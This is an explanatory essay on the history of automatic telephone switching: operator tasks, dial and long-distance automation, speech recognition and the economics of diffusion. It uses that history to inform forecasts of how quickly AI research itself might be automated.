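# Gradual and Abrupt Automation of Skilled Work: Telephone Switching, Comparable Cases and Forecasts for AI Research

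## What does it mean for automation to be gradual or abrupt?

Automation means that a machine does work that a person did before. Economists and historians have tried to measure how quickly it has changed farming, weaving, telephone service and much office work over the past two centuries. Their answers range from minutes to most of a century, sometimes for the same machine. The automatic telephone switch is a well-documented example. The Bell System, the group of companies led by American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) that ran most US telephone service until 1984, could move a town from human operators to dial equipment in a few minutes, but it did not convert its last town until 1978, almost ninety years after the switch was invented.

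This history is relevant to the automation of AI research. AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, and some plan to hand over the whole process. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about such plans, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Researchers, forecasters and policy experts there easily talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds, and some of the confusion came from the terms they used.

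### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as connecting a local call or debugging a program. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A job is fully automated only when machines do every task in it, which almost never happens. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census through to 2010. Many had disappeared, including boardinghouse keepers, because demand for their services declined, and telegraph operators, because the telegraph became obsolete. Only the elevator operator had disappeared mainly because a machine took over the work.

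Partial automation can go very far and leave the job standing. Nineteenth-century machines removed 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, and the number of weaving jobs rose, because cheap cloth sold in much larger amounts. (Output must have grown roughly fiftyfold or more, since each yard needed only a fiftieth of the old labour.)

Writers disagree about whether a machine that helps workers without replacing them counts as automation. Bessen counts any machine that cuts the labour time a task needs. Toner and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any use of AI that speeds up AI research. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, a study of AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) reserve it for machines that replace manual labour in a task. This narrow sense is the useful one for asking when a process no longer involves people.

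*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures whether AI output could help workers or replace them. Experienced workers scored the output of 41 AI models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task, using a scale from 1 to 9. A score from 4 to 6 means that the output is useful once a person has edited it, and a score of 7 or more means that a manager would accept it as it stands. About 60% of outputs reached 7, and 27% reached 9, the mark for work better than an average employee's. The share of work that AI "can do" therefore depends on the score required. These figures measure only the models' abilities, and an employer may keep paying people for a task for years after a machine could do it.

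### Four intervals

Four stretches of time lie between an invention and the end of a job, and people often run them together:

- development, from the invention to a machine that matches people at the task
- uptake, from that match to the first serious use, by an organisation that relies on the result
- diffusion, from first use to use nearly everywhere
- completion, from the first task that machines take over to the last task in the job

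The stages of automation can differ greatly in length. By Feigenbaum and Gross's dates, the telephone switch took 28 years to develop (1889 to about 1917), uptake in the Bell System took 2 years, and diffusion took 59. Completion took longer than all of these, because the switch connected local calls while operators still handled long-distance and information calls. The United States still had 40,000 operators in 1984, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019).

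The boundaries are less clear than a list suggests. La Porte, Indiana, had an automatic exchange in 1892, a quarter of a century before AT&T recommended the equipment for large cities. An automatic exchange could be good enough for a rural company that struggled to staff a switchboard overnight before it was good enough for a company with a million possible connections to make. A claim that a machine "matches people" should therefore specify where and for which buyer.

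The length of each interval also depends on different factors. Development depends mostly on engineers and uptake on managers. Diffusion depends on what conversion costs and saves at each further site, and completion on the tasks that machines still do badly. A forecaster who applies the telephone's ninety years to AI includes 28 years of engineering, which do not apply if a model already does the task well.

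### One hundred exchanges

Whether automation looks gradual or abrupt also depends on whether one looks at a single workplace or a whole country. A hypothetical country has 100 telephone exchanges, the local offices where operators connect calls. Each exchange serves one town and has 40 operators. Each changes from operators to automatic equipment in a single night, called its cutover, and the next morning 10 operators remain for the calls that the equipment cannot handle. Five exchanges cut over in the first decade, 20 in the second, 50 in the third, 20 in the fourth and the last 5 in the fifth.

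In any one town, the share of local calls that machines connect jumps from 0 to 100% overnight. Nationally, the share rises along an S-shaped curve over 50 years, gaining 5 percentage points a year in the busiest decade. Nobody in the country experiences this gradual rise, because the national curve is the sum of 100 towns' overnight changes on different dates.

The number of operators is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on telephone traffic, which grows. The last column of the table assumes that calls double over the 50 years at an even pace, and that each exchange needs operators in proportion to its calls.

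| Year | Exchanges converted | Operators, level traffic | Operators, traffic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 3,850 | 4,620 |
| 20 | 25 | 3,250 | 4,550 |
| 30 | 75 | 1,750 | 2,800 |
| 40 | 95 | 1,150 | 2,070 |
| 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

With growing traffic, there are more operators in year 20 than at the start, even though a quarter of the towns have by then lost three-quarters of their operating jobs. An economist who looked only at the total number of operators might conclude that the machine had little effect.

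Telephone switching was automated abruptly in many cities but gradually across the country. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80% in a city after its cutover, immediately and permanently. Across the Bell System, the share of telephones on dial service rose from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940, less than 3 percentage points a year. Price puts the national number of operators at about 178,000 in 1920 and 342,000 in the middle of the century, so the occupation was growing while city after city lost most of its operators. The pace also depended on the firm, since a small company with one exchange could convert in a single step, while a Bell company with dozens of exchanges needed decades. Cities of more than 100,000 people usually converted piece by piece, so automation could be gradual even within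 one city.

The national curve in the example is smooth because there are many exchanges and they convert on different dates. With four exchanges instead of 100, the curve would move in jumps of 25 percentage points. If all 100 converted on the same night, the national change would be as abrupt as the change in a single town. This matters for AI research because it has few leading companies.

Change looks more gradual across a whole economy than within a single industry. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured the share of Americans in each broad group of occupations since 1880. Farming employed more than 40% of workers in 1880 and about 3% in 1970, a loss of some 4 points a decade, although steam traction engines had raised productivity in threshing more than a hundredfold. They conclude that breakthroughs often come suddenly but are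 adopted gradually. That fits national employment shares, but the change might have seemed abrupt to a farmhand whose employer had just bought a threshing machine.

At the smallest scale, that of the single task, the speed of AI progress depends on which figure is quoted. Mertens and colleagues contrast two patterns. In a "crashing wave", models go within a short time from nearly always failing a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", success rates rise gradually on all tasks together. The pattern depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, a small increase in the length of task a model can handle moves a whole band of tasks from failure to success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had measured a steep fall on software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues found a shallow fall on their broader set of workplace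 tasks, where making a task ten times as long lowers the chance of an acceptable output by only about 7 percentage points.

They therefore favour the tide. From the same data they calculate that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. The two results are consistent because a tenfold difference in task length changes the success rate by only 7 points. At that doubling rate, a tenfold gain in length takes about nine months, so the success rate on a single task rises by 8 to 10 points a year. The sample leaves out tasks for which AI was expected to save less than a tenth of the time, so a gentle slope across the tasks that suit AI is weak evidence about the last tasks in a job to be automated.

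### Why the last task matters in AI research

AI research, which companies usually call AI R&D, is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a sequence in which researchers generate ideas and choose among them, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results, which feed the next round of ideas. Designing experiments includes writing and debugging code and collecting data, and running them sometimes involves many machines that need constant monitoring. Toner and colleagues sort much the same tasks by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, try to explain unexpected results and decide which experiments should get computing time, while research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and look for efficiency gains.

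AI's role in this sequence can range from making suggestions to carrying out all of it as teams of artificial researchers. The tasks themselves may also change along the way. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI does more, people may shift towards checking that experiments were sound, so the point at which automation is complete can move as companies approach it.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposes on Planned Obsolescence that we judge how far automation has gone by imagining all the people removed and asking how much output would fall. In farming it would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters do nothing unattended. Removing the machines instead would probably cut the harvest by well over 90%. Both losses can be this large because people and machines need each other. Cotra defines adequacy as the point when machines alone can produce anything at all, however badly.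 Parity comes when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as it would in chess. An industry can therefore depend on machines for nearly all its output, as farming does, without having reached adequacy.

For most work, how long automation takes to complete matters mainly to the workers and their employers. AI research is different because, unlike a dial exchange, an AI system that does AI research helps to make its successor, which may then do the research better. While people still do some of the tasks, their pace limits this feedback loop. If a project has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the project runs at most ten times as fast. Automating the tenth step removes that limit, though the supply of computing power may impose another. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will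 AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could then overcome diminishing returns, in which each improvement tends to take more effort than the one before.

A long completion interval would give companies and governments years in which people still take part in the research and can see where it is heading, although Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken as AI does more of the work. A short interval would leave little time to react.

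Most people with firm views at the Georgetown workshop fell into two groups. One group expects AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly and go on to far exceed any person's abilities. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, for example, predicts that the largest gains will arrive over months or years. The other group expects slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in at least some important areas.

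## In what order did machines take over the telephone operator's work?

Machines first took over the operators' most common task, connecting local calls. They didn't take over collect calls, which the recipient pays for, until around 1990. Operators kept part of their job for a century after the first automatic exchange opened, and AT&T still employed 18,000 of them in 1992.

### The job at the switchboard

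In a city with several exchanges, most calls went through at least two operators, nearly all of them young women. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, a lamp on the switchboard lit up when a caller was waiting, and an "A" operator asked what number the caller wanted. On some switchboards she could connect a local call herself, but more often she passed the request to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the connection. Engineers writing in Bell Laboratories Record (1930) add that the "A" operator connected the caller to an idle trunk, a line between exchanges, and the "B" operator connected the trunk to the line wanted. Sometimes a "tandem" operator had to link the two exchanges first.

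At busy times an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator handled 800 to 1,000. The "A" operator was slower partly because she also monitored the calls, timed them and wrote the tickets the company used to prepare its bills.

Other operators specialised. Long-distance operators built up connections between cities, information operators looked up numbers by name or address, and intercept operators helped callers who had a wrong number or a faulty line. In a small town one woman might do most of this herself, and some towns had too few calls to pay for an operator at night or at weekends.

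In the early decades, operators also did work that had little to do with switching. Price describes operators who knew their 50 to 100 customers by name. If nobody answered, the operator might try to find the person around town, or take a message and call later to deliver it. She made wake-up calls, gave out the weather and sports scores, and summoned the police or a doctor.

How skilled this work was is debatable. Feigenbaum and Gross call it "middle-skill", based on the wages and hiring criteria. Applicants were expected to have finished high school and to have good eyesight, legible handwriting, quick arithmetic and patience with irritable customers. New operators needed months of practice before they could handle several calls at overlapping stages. But up to 40% of operators left each year, which implies an average stay of about two and a half years. The hiring criteria also reflected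 the image the company wanted to project. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history site, the company rejected women with "foreign" accents and gave even native speakers elocution lessons.

Operating was a demanding job, but a capable person could learn it in months, whereas a research scientist trains for years. The telephone case is therefore better evidence of how a job can be divided into tasks than of how long it takes to automate difficult ones.

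### Local calls

Switchboards were partly automated long before dialing was introduced. At first, callers had to ring for the operator's attention. Engineers then added a relay that lit a lamp in front of her when the caller lifted the receiver, and equipment that rang the called telephone and stopped when someone answered. Bell Laboratories Record (1931) treats these devices as parts of a system that people still operated. The devices saved the operator a few movements on each call but did not change the rest of her job.

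Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, went further with a switch he invented in 1889 and patented in 1891. In the version that spread, each turn of the telephone's dial sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange, which connected the caller's line to the line dialled. The switch did the connecting work of both the "A" and the "B" operator.

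Strowger offered the technology to the Bell System, which did not reply. His customers were mostly independent telephone companies in small towns and rural areas. Bell companies used some automatic equipment in this period, but as a stopgap in places still too small to justify an operator. By 1910, about 300,000 of more than 11 million US subscribers, less than 3%, had automatic service.

The Bell System installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. (Price dates its first fully automated office to December 1921, possibly because he applies a stricter definition.) The share of Bell telephones on dial rose from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940, a little more slowly than Bell's managers had hoped. Bell Laboratories Record (1929) reports an expectation that more than half would be on dial by 1934, but at the decade's average pace the share would have passed half in 1936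 or 1937. The last conversions came decades later, mostly because dial equipment saved little in small places. Pacific Bell converted the Bell System's last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina, a Californian island with about 2,000 residents, at midnight on 4 June 1978.

Dial service removed most, but not all, of the operators' work at an exchange. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that it cut the need for operators by about two-thirds, and AT&T's engineers had predicted 70 to 80% for large cities. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, and served subscribers who did not yet have a dial. Some dial offices also kept "B" operators, and Bell engineers were designing a new "B" board for them in 1930, presumably for calls from exchanges without dials. The women who stayed were older on average, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign that the remaining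 calls needed more experience.

### Long-distance calls

A long-distance call originally passed through a chain of operators, each connecting it one step closer to its destination. Machines replaced these operators from the middle of the chain outwards. During the 1920s and 1930s, according to *Automatic Switching for Nationwide Telephone Service* (1952), Bell companies in Southern California, Connecticut and Ohio adapted local dial equipment so that an operator in one town could complete a call to a nearby town without an operator there. In 1943 Philadelphia received the first large switch built for long-distance traffic. By the end of 1948, operators were dialling about a tenth of all Bell long-distance calls straight through to some 300 cities, using sets of ten buttons that were at least twice as fast as a dial.

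This stage removed the operators in the middle and at the far end of the chain. The first operator, who spoke to the caller, kept her job and became much more productive. She still took the request, keyed the number, timed the call and wrote the ticket.

By 1954 operators completed more than 40% of long-distance calls this way. The switches could have accepted the same digits from customers, but *Centralized Automatic Message Accounting System* (1954) explains that customers could not use the system until an automatic device recorded the billing information. For local calls in big cities a simple counter was enough, because it could add one unit for an ordinary call and several for a more expensive one. A long-distance bill had to show who had called whom and for how long, which the operator had always written down.

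Writing the billing ticket was the dullest part of an operator's work, but for some years it was the reason that calls a machine could already connect still needed an operator. Someone listing the hard parts of the job in 1940 would probably have left it out.

Bell first removed the obstacle in Englewood, New Jersey, where about 10,000 customers began dialling their own long-distance calls in 1951. They used the ten-digit numbers, with area codes, that Bell had introduced a few years earlier for its operators. Customers in the major cities had the service by the early 1960s, but the rest of the country didn't get it until the 1970s.

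Even then, many exchanges had no equipment to identify the line a call came from. At those exchanges, an operator came on for a few seconds, asked callers for their own number and keyed it in, and the equipment handled the rest of the call.

### The calls that still needed a person

As machines began to take over dialling and billing, some careful observers thought the remaining work was safe. In 1964 Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, an economist at Barnard College, listed the calls that no machine would completely handle "in the foreseeable future". They included person-to-person calls (for which the caller pays only if a named person comes to the telephone), credit-card calls, information calls, conference calls, emergency calls and long-distance calls from coin telephones. Conversable Economist's *Telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020) reprints the passage.

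Five years later Bell began to automate parts of these calls, installing the first Traffic Service Position System in Morristown, New Jersey, in January 1969. *Traffic Service Position System No. 1* (Bell System Technical Journal, 1979) describes how the work changed. On the old switchboards an operator plugged in cords, timed each call and wrote down its details. The new system replaced the cords with an electronic console of lamps and buttons. Callers dialled the number themselves even when they wanted an operator's help. A computer recorded the caller's number and the number dialled, timed the conversation and calculated the charge for coin calls. The operator talked to the customer, used her judgement when needed and pressed the right button.

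At first the system could not handle conference calls, calls to ships and vehicles, or the special treatment hotel calls required. Bell added functions one at a time through new software. One computed the charges for a hotel guest's calls, including tax, and printed them on a teletypewriter at the hotel within seconds. By the end of 1978, about 135 of these systems served more than 80% of Bell customers. Meanwhile, in large cities, another machine had taken over the intercept operators' work. It played a computer-assembled message explaining why a number no longer worked and giving the new one.

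Coin calls came next. The computer already calculated the price, but an operator still had to tell the caller what it was and check that the coins went in. Bell first tested partial automation in a three-month trial in Chicago. Operators typed the charges and then the coin deposits into a minicomputer, which joined recorded fragments of speech into sentences and played them to the caller. The trial gave the engineers the design rules for a service that could complete a coin call without an operator. The finished version opened in Phoenix, Arizona, in November 1977. Only three installations were running at the end of 1978, with about 20 more on the way, and operators still handled coin calls everywhere else.

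When the last manual exchange closed that year, operators still handled about 15% of long-distance calls, although almost every US telephone could dial such calls directly. These were mainly person-to-person, collect and credit-card calls and calls from hotels and coin telephones. On an average business day, operators placed 13.1 million calls and came on the line another 5.2 million times to give assistance or ask for the caller's number.

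About 60,000 people did this work, an average of roughly 220 placed calls a day each. An "A" operator of the 1940s could connect as many in one busy hour. The comparison is rough, because not everyone works every day and no day consists only of busy hours. Still, the remaining calls evidently took much longer to handle than the ones machines had taken over.

By 1979 Bell's engineers also planned to use the coin equipment to handle credit-card and collect calls without an operator. But for collect calls, a machine had to interpret a person's answer. John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Laboratories, had argued in 1969 that speech recognition was futile because understanding speech required knowledge of language and everyday life that no machine had. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, a 1994 survey, supports his view of general speech but shows that this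 mattered less than he thought, because an operator taking a billing request needs to know only which of a few kinds of call the customer wants.

Bell Northern Research, a Canadian laboratory, first automated the last step in setting up a collect call. In its system, which the regional company Ameritech introduced in 1989, a recording told the person who answered that they had a collect call, and the machine had to distinguish "yes" from "no". AT&T also wanted to automate the first step, using a vocabulary of five entries: "collect", "calling card", "person-to-person", "third number" and "operator".

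In AT&T's early trials, about 20% of customers' responses contained something besides the system's vocabulary words, such as background noise or a whole sentence like "I want to make a collect call please". In 1990 AT&T addressed this with wordspotting, a method that finds a key word within whatever else the caller says. Field trials using wordspotting automated about 95% of the calls that were candidates for speech recognition, a figure that excludes calls the system was never meant to handle.

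AT&T announced the national service in March 1992. It would replace 3,000 to 6,000 operators by the end of 1994 and close 21 of 31 operator offices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators*. The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* puts the total number of operators at 18,000, so AT&T planned to cut between a sixth and a third of the jobs. Callers could still reach a person by saying "operator", and they were also connected to one if the computer could not match what they said to a word in its vocabulary. Lauren Weinstein, a telecommunications consultant, warned that the system might mistake "I don't know" for "no" and hang up.

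Directory assistance took longer to automate, because a caller might ask for any of thousands of names. In a trial planned for Canada around that time, the machine would recognise only the caller's language and the name of the city. It would then pass the call to an operator, whose screen would already show both.

### Work that moved to the caller

An operator understood a spoken request and then acted on it. Most of these stages automated only the action. From 1892 until the late 1980s, telephone engineers had callers enter their requests as digits, so the machines did not have to understand speech.

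Bell's managers recognized at the time that the dial shifted work to customers, and they counted this against it. "So-called automated switching meant the customer was actually doing work," the historian Milton Mueller told Price. Callers now had to find the number in a directory and dial it correctly. Bell taught them through newspaper and radio announcements, film previews and demonstrations in person, and some were annoyed at having to place their own calls. The company also had to redesign the numbers. In large cities callers had asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but a dial had no names on it. The solution was to print letters beside the digits so that people could dial the start of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross single out this invention, saying that dial service might have been impossible without it.

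Later stages gave the caller more to do. Callers dialled ten digits to reach another city directly. After 1969 they also dialled the number for collect and credit-card calls, which an operator had previously done for them, and those with international service dialled a prefix and a country code. AT&T's estimate that the dial would reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80% covered only the labour the company paid for, not the time callers spent dialling. The net time added may have been small, since callers also stopped waiting for an operator to answer.

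Speech recognition was the first stage at which a machine did a rough version of the operator's listening. Early recognisers required callers to say exactly the right word and nothing else. Wordspotting moved part of that burden back to the machine by picking out the word from the surrounding speech.

Some of the operator's tasks passed to unpaid callers, and some services ended, at least in their old form. For example, a dial exchange could not hunt for a customer around town or take a message and deliver it later. The tasks that machines took over therefore account for only part of how the job shrank.

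### How many operators there were

Operator numbers nearly doubled in the three decades after Norfolk. The figures in the table below are not directly comparable, because no two sources count the same people. Some include only the telephone industry, while others add operators on private switchboards at hotels, hospitals and other businesses.

The figures from the early 1930s on come from several sources. Morven's *The Operator*, a museum exhibit, counts women in the Bell System in 1938. FRED's *Employed full time*, an official series, covers women working full time as operators for any employer. West Side Rag, a New York neighbourhood news site, quotes a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for 2021.

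| Year | Operators | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | about 178,000 | national | Price |
| 1930 | nearly 190,000 | telephone industry | Feigenbaum and Gross |
| 1938 | 115,000 | women in the Bell System | Morven |
| about 1950 | about 342,000 | national | Price |
| 1960 | under 250,000 | national | Price |
| 1978 | about 60,000 | long-distance calls and assistance | Bell System Technical Journal |
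| 1992 | 18,000 | AT&T only | Christian Science Monitor |
| 2000 | 66,000 | women, full time, any employer | FRED |
| 2007 | 23,000 | women, full time, any employer | FRED |
| 2021 | fewer than 4,000 | national | West Side Rag |

The table leaves out Price's figure of 40,000 operators for 1984. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 66,000 women working full-time as operators in 2000, and it probably covers only part of the occupation. West Side Rag gives an official peak of 420,000 in the 1970s, which must include private switchboards if Price is right about 1960.

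The number of operators could rise after 1919 because traffic grew, as in the example of the 100 exchanges. If dial service cut the need for operators by two-thirds, and a third of telephones had it in 1930, the saving across the whole system was roughly two-ninths, or 22%. A 29% increase in calls would offset that. By 1940, with 60% of telephones on dial, calls would have had to increase by 67%. These estimates assume that every telephone needed the same operator time. The saving was probably larger, because Bell converted the big cities first, and their calls took the most labour to connect. From 1902 to 1937, the number of calls in the United States grew about sixfold.

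The rise was not steady. Bell had nearly 80% of US telephones in the early 1930s, and if it also employed about that share of the 190,000 operators in 1930, it had some 150,000. By 1938 it had 115,000 women at the switchboards, about a quarter fewer, after years of rapid conversion and economic depression. The Second World War then halted conversions because the government restricted the use of copper wire. Traffic kept growing, so the exchanges that still had operators needed more of them, as did long-distance service, where customers could not yet dial for themselves.

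The number of operators began to fall in the 1950s, as local conversion resumed and customers started to dial between cities. By 1960 it had dropped by more than a quarter from its mid-century level. At the end of the 1970s some people in the industry still thought that growing traffic might raise it again, much as Baker had expected it to level off. AT&T has since withdrawn operators from its digital landline service, where dialing 0 no longer reaches anyone.

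## Why did automatic switching take about ninety years to spread?

AT&T seems to have been well placed to automate early. It had capital and capable managers, it made its own equipment, and its engineers knew about automatic switching almost from the start. In a 2023 presentation, Feigenbaum and Gross reviewed the usual reasons firms are slow to adopt new machines and concluded that these would not have held AT&T back. In the final version of their study, published in Management Science in 2024, they explain the delay in two parts. For roughly the first thirty years, the machine was no better than the operators, and AT&T could not change how it connected calls without changing much of the rest of its business. For the next sixty, the machine saved money in big cities but not yet in small towns.

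### Thirty years of catching up with the operators

The first automatic systems could serve few telephones. According to a reference article from EBSCO, a system that Ezra Gilliland built in 1884 could serve 15, and the one Strowger patented in 1891 could serve 99. Callers on Strowger's system sent a two-digit number by pressing two buttons up to nine times each.

In 1900 even basic facts about the performance of automatic switching were in dispute. Local authorities in Springfield, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a company's application to run an automatic service in competition with Bell. Purple Motes' *Bell System response to automatic telephony* (2010), a blog post based on a trade journal's report, lists the arguments. Bell's expert, Isaiah Farnham, said that more than half of the 100 calls he placed on an automatic system had failed. He timed a connection at 11 seconds, against about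 4 for Bell's Springfield operators, and warned that anyone dialling on a damp floor would get a shock. The applicant's expert replied that a practised caller needed one second per digit, or three seconds in an exchange with fewer than 1,000 lines.

Neither witness was neutral, but AT&T's engineers were also unimpressed in private, where they had less reason to exaggerate. They tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. They studied independent companies' exchanges in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and elsewhere in 1904, and tested the system almost continuously from 1907. The operators' equipment was improving too, and AT&T considered manual service fast, accurate and dependable in exchanges of nearly every size. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, automatic equipment took another decade to match operators on speed and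 errors. AT&T's estimates did not suggest savings in large cities until then.

### What the switchboard was connected to

Feigenbaum and Gross describe connecting calls as an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with nearly every other task in the business. Bell had designed its whole service on the assumption that an operator would answer, so its telephones had no dials. In dial exchanges, Bell needed other ways to time calls for billing and to help callers who had trouble. Some exchanges needed a new building for the equipment. Bell's engineers also had to develop partly mechanical switchboards so that calls could pass between converted exchanges and those that still had operators.

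Automation also changed a telephone company's accounts. Operators' wages were a running cost that grew with traffic, but the company had to buy switches in advance and recover the money over many years. As a result, it often wanted to change its prices, and regulators had to approve the new ones.

Some of the missing pieces were small, such as the letters beside the digits on the dial, which let callers enter an exchange's name and required no advance in switching. Big cities needed the names because four digits can distinguish only 10,000 lines. London used lettered dials from 1927. Someone who wanted Euston 1234 could dial EUS 1234, which the equipment received as 387 1234, or could say "Euston 1234" to an operator at an exchange without dials. The same directory entry worked for both kinds of exchange, which mattered because London would have both for years.

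Feigenbaum and Gross claim that dial service might have been impossible without letters on the dial. That may go too far, because a city could have numbered its exchanges instead of naming them. But every subscriber would then have had to learn new, longer numbers, and every operator a new set of codes, while half the city still had manual service.

The experience of the independent companies partly supports this argument. A town with one exchange had no exchange names to translate and no neighbouring exchanges to link, and a new company could issue dial telephones from its first day. By 1915, the independents had about 400,000 automatic lines and Bell had practically none, according to Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010). But the independents that AT&T visited in 1904 were running automatic exchanges in sizeable cities, so the connections between tasks did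 not rule out automation in a city. Those connections probably made it more expensive for a company that had already built its system around operators.

Feigenbaum and Gross also looked for signs of reorganisation in census records from 1910 to 1940. They compared the telephone workforce in cities of up to 100,000 people before and after conversion, using unconverted cities as the control group. Converted cities lost operators and also ended up with about a tenth more telephone clerks and managers, some 14% more electrical engineers and about a tenth fewer electricians. This pattern fits a business that had to reorganise its work as well as replace its switchboards. But these occupational groups were small and the changes came with conversion, so they are not evidence that the need to reorganise had held AT&T back before 1917.

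The evidence for interdependence as a cause comes from AT&T's own records and is ambiguous. Feigenbaum and Gross note that the company's papers focus on improving the switching equipment and mention the accompanying changes mostly in passing, as one would expect if the equipment was the main obstacle. Interdependence probably lengthened the first thirty years, but nobody has worked out by how much. It explains less of the following sixty, because AT&T eventually had a routine for converting a town, from installing the equipment to teaching subscribers to dial.

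### The cost of connecting everyone to everyone

The later delay had more to do with the size of towns. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so the number grows roughly with the square of the network's size. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Operators there had to reach more positions on the switchboard, learn more exchange names and pass more calls through other exchanges.

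Feigenbaum and Gross simplify this by assuming that the cost of service is proportional to the number of possible connections. If each one costs c with operators and c′ with automatic equipment, the yearly saving from conversion is approximately:

(c − c′)Q²/2

The total saving is 500,000 times the saving per connection for 1,000 subscribers, and 50 million times for 10,000 subscribers. A town with ten times as many subscribers saves a hundred times as much in total, or ten times as much per subscriber.

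The table uses invented prices to illustrate the consequences, with conversion saving a tenth of a cent a year on each possible connection and the equipment costing $3 a year per subscriber.

| Subscribers | Possible connections | Saving per year | Equipment per year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,000 | $500 | $3,000 | −$2,500 |
| 6,000 | 18 million | $18,000 | $18,000 | $0 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

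At these prices, a company would convert the town of 10,000 subscribers at once but not the town of 1,000. If the equipment's price halved, the break-even size would fall from 6,000 subscribers to 3,000. A village with 200 subscribers would save only 10 cents per subscriber, so the price would have to fall to one-thirtieth of its original level for the village to break even. Feigenbaum and Gross add that technologies tend to improve more slowly over time, which would lengthen the wait in small places. Some towns reached the threshold by growing, but 43.5% of Americans lived in rural areas in 1940, and more than a quarter still did in 1980.

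Labour probably grew more slowly than the square of the network's size. Operators handled actual calls, and people do not make ten times as many calls because their network has ten times as many members. If labour had grown with the square of the network, the industry should have needed many more workers per call as it expanded. But Feigenbaum and Gross's own figures show that employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0 between 1902 and 1917, when nearly all service was manual and the number of US telephones grew fivefold. This was partly because much of the growth happened in new exchanges and because switchboards improved.

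Whether costs rose with scale also depends on the unit of output. Mueller (1989), in *The Telephone War*, a history of competition between Bell and the independents, reports that people in the industry generally believed the average cost of local service rose with the number of subscribers. He also cites a 1931 textbook on public utilities that called this hard to establish, because nobody had settled how to measure a telephone exchange's output, which could be subscribers, calls or possible connections.

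However, the scale argument holds even if the saving does not grow exactly with the square of the number of subscribers (Q). If it grew with Q to the power of 1.5, ten times as many subscribers would still make the saving about 32 times as large.

The formula fits the smallest exchanges worst. An exchange with 50 subscribers had almost no complexity, but it still needed an operator, and staffing it overnight cost nearly as much as in a town several times the size. This is why some rural companies wanted automatic equipment in the 1890s, long before Bell did.

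Price, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, draws nearly the opposite lesson from this early period. He notes that in most industries large firms adopt expensive machines first because they can spread the cost. Small firms adopted automatic telephone switching first, he argues, because costs rose with each added customer even on automatic equipment. Mueller told him that the industry did not fully escape this problem until digital switching arrived in the 1960s.

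The two accounts are easier to reconcile if c′, the cost of a connection by machine, was not the same everywhere. Early Strowger equipment worked tolerably in small exchanges but badly in big cities. AT&T set up research groups around 1906 to design switches for large cities, and put the first partly mechanical ones into service in Newark in 1915. Britain's standard Strowger equipment did not suit London either, so the city had to wait until 1927 for a modified version. Once suitable equipment existed, larger cities began to convert ahead of smaller ones. Cities first converted before 1920, mostly by independent companies, had an average of 39,000 adults in 1910. The average was 117,000 for those first converted between 1921 and 1925.

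### Which cities converted first

After that, the average size fell steadily. It was 44,000 adults for cities first converted in the late 1920s, 18,000 for the early 1930s and 9,000 for the late 1930s. Cities that had not converted by 1940 averaged 4,000. Feigenbaum and Gross also ranked the cities in their sample by size and calculated the share that had at least some automatic service by 1940.

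| Rank by 1910 population | Share at least partly automatic by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

Purple Motes reports a similar pattern for individual exchanges. In 1936 the average automatic exchange served about 5,900 telephones, more than twice as many as the average manual one. The most old-fashioned exchanges, which did not supply power to their subscribers' telephones, averaged 180. By the formula above, an exchange of 5,900 would save more than 1,000 times as much as one of 180. Company size mattered much less. Among companies with more than 1,000 telephones and some automatic service in 1939, the larger ones were not noticeably further along in automating.

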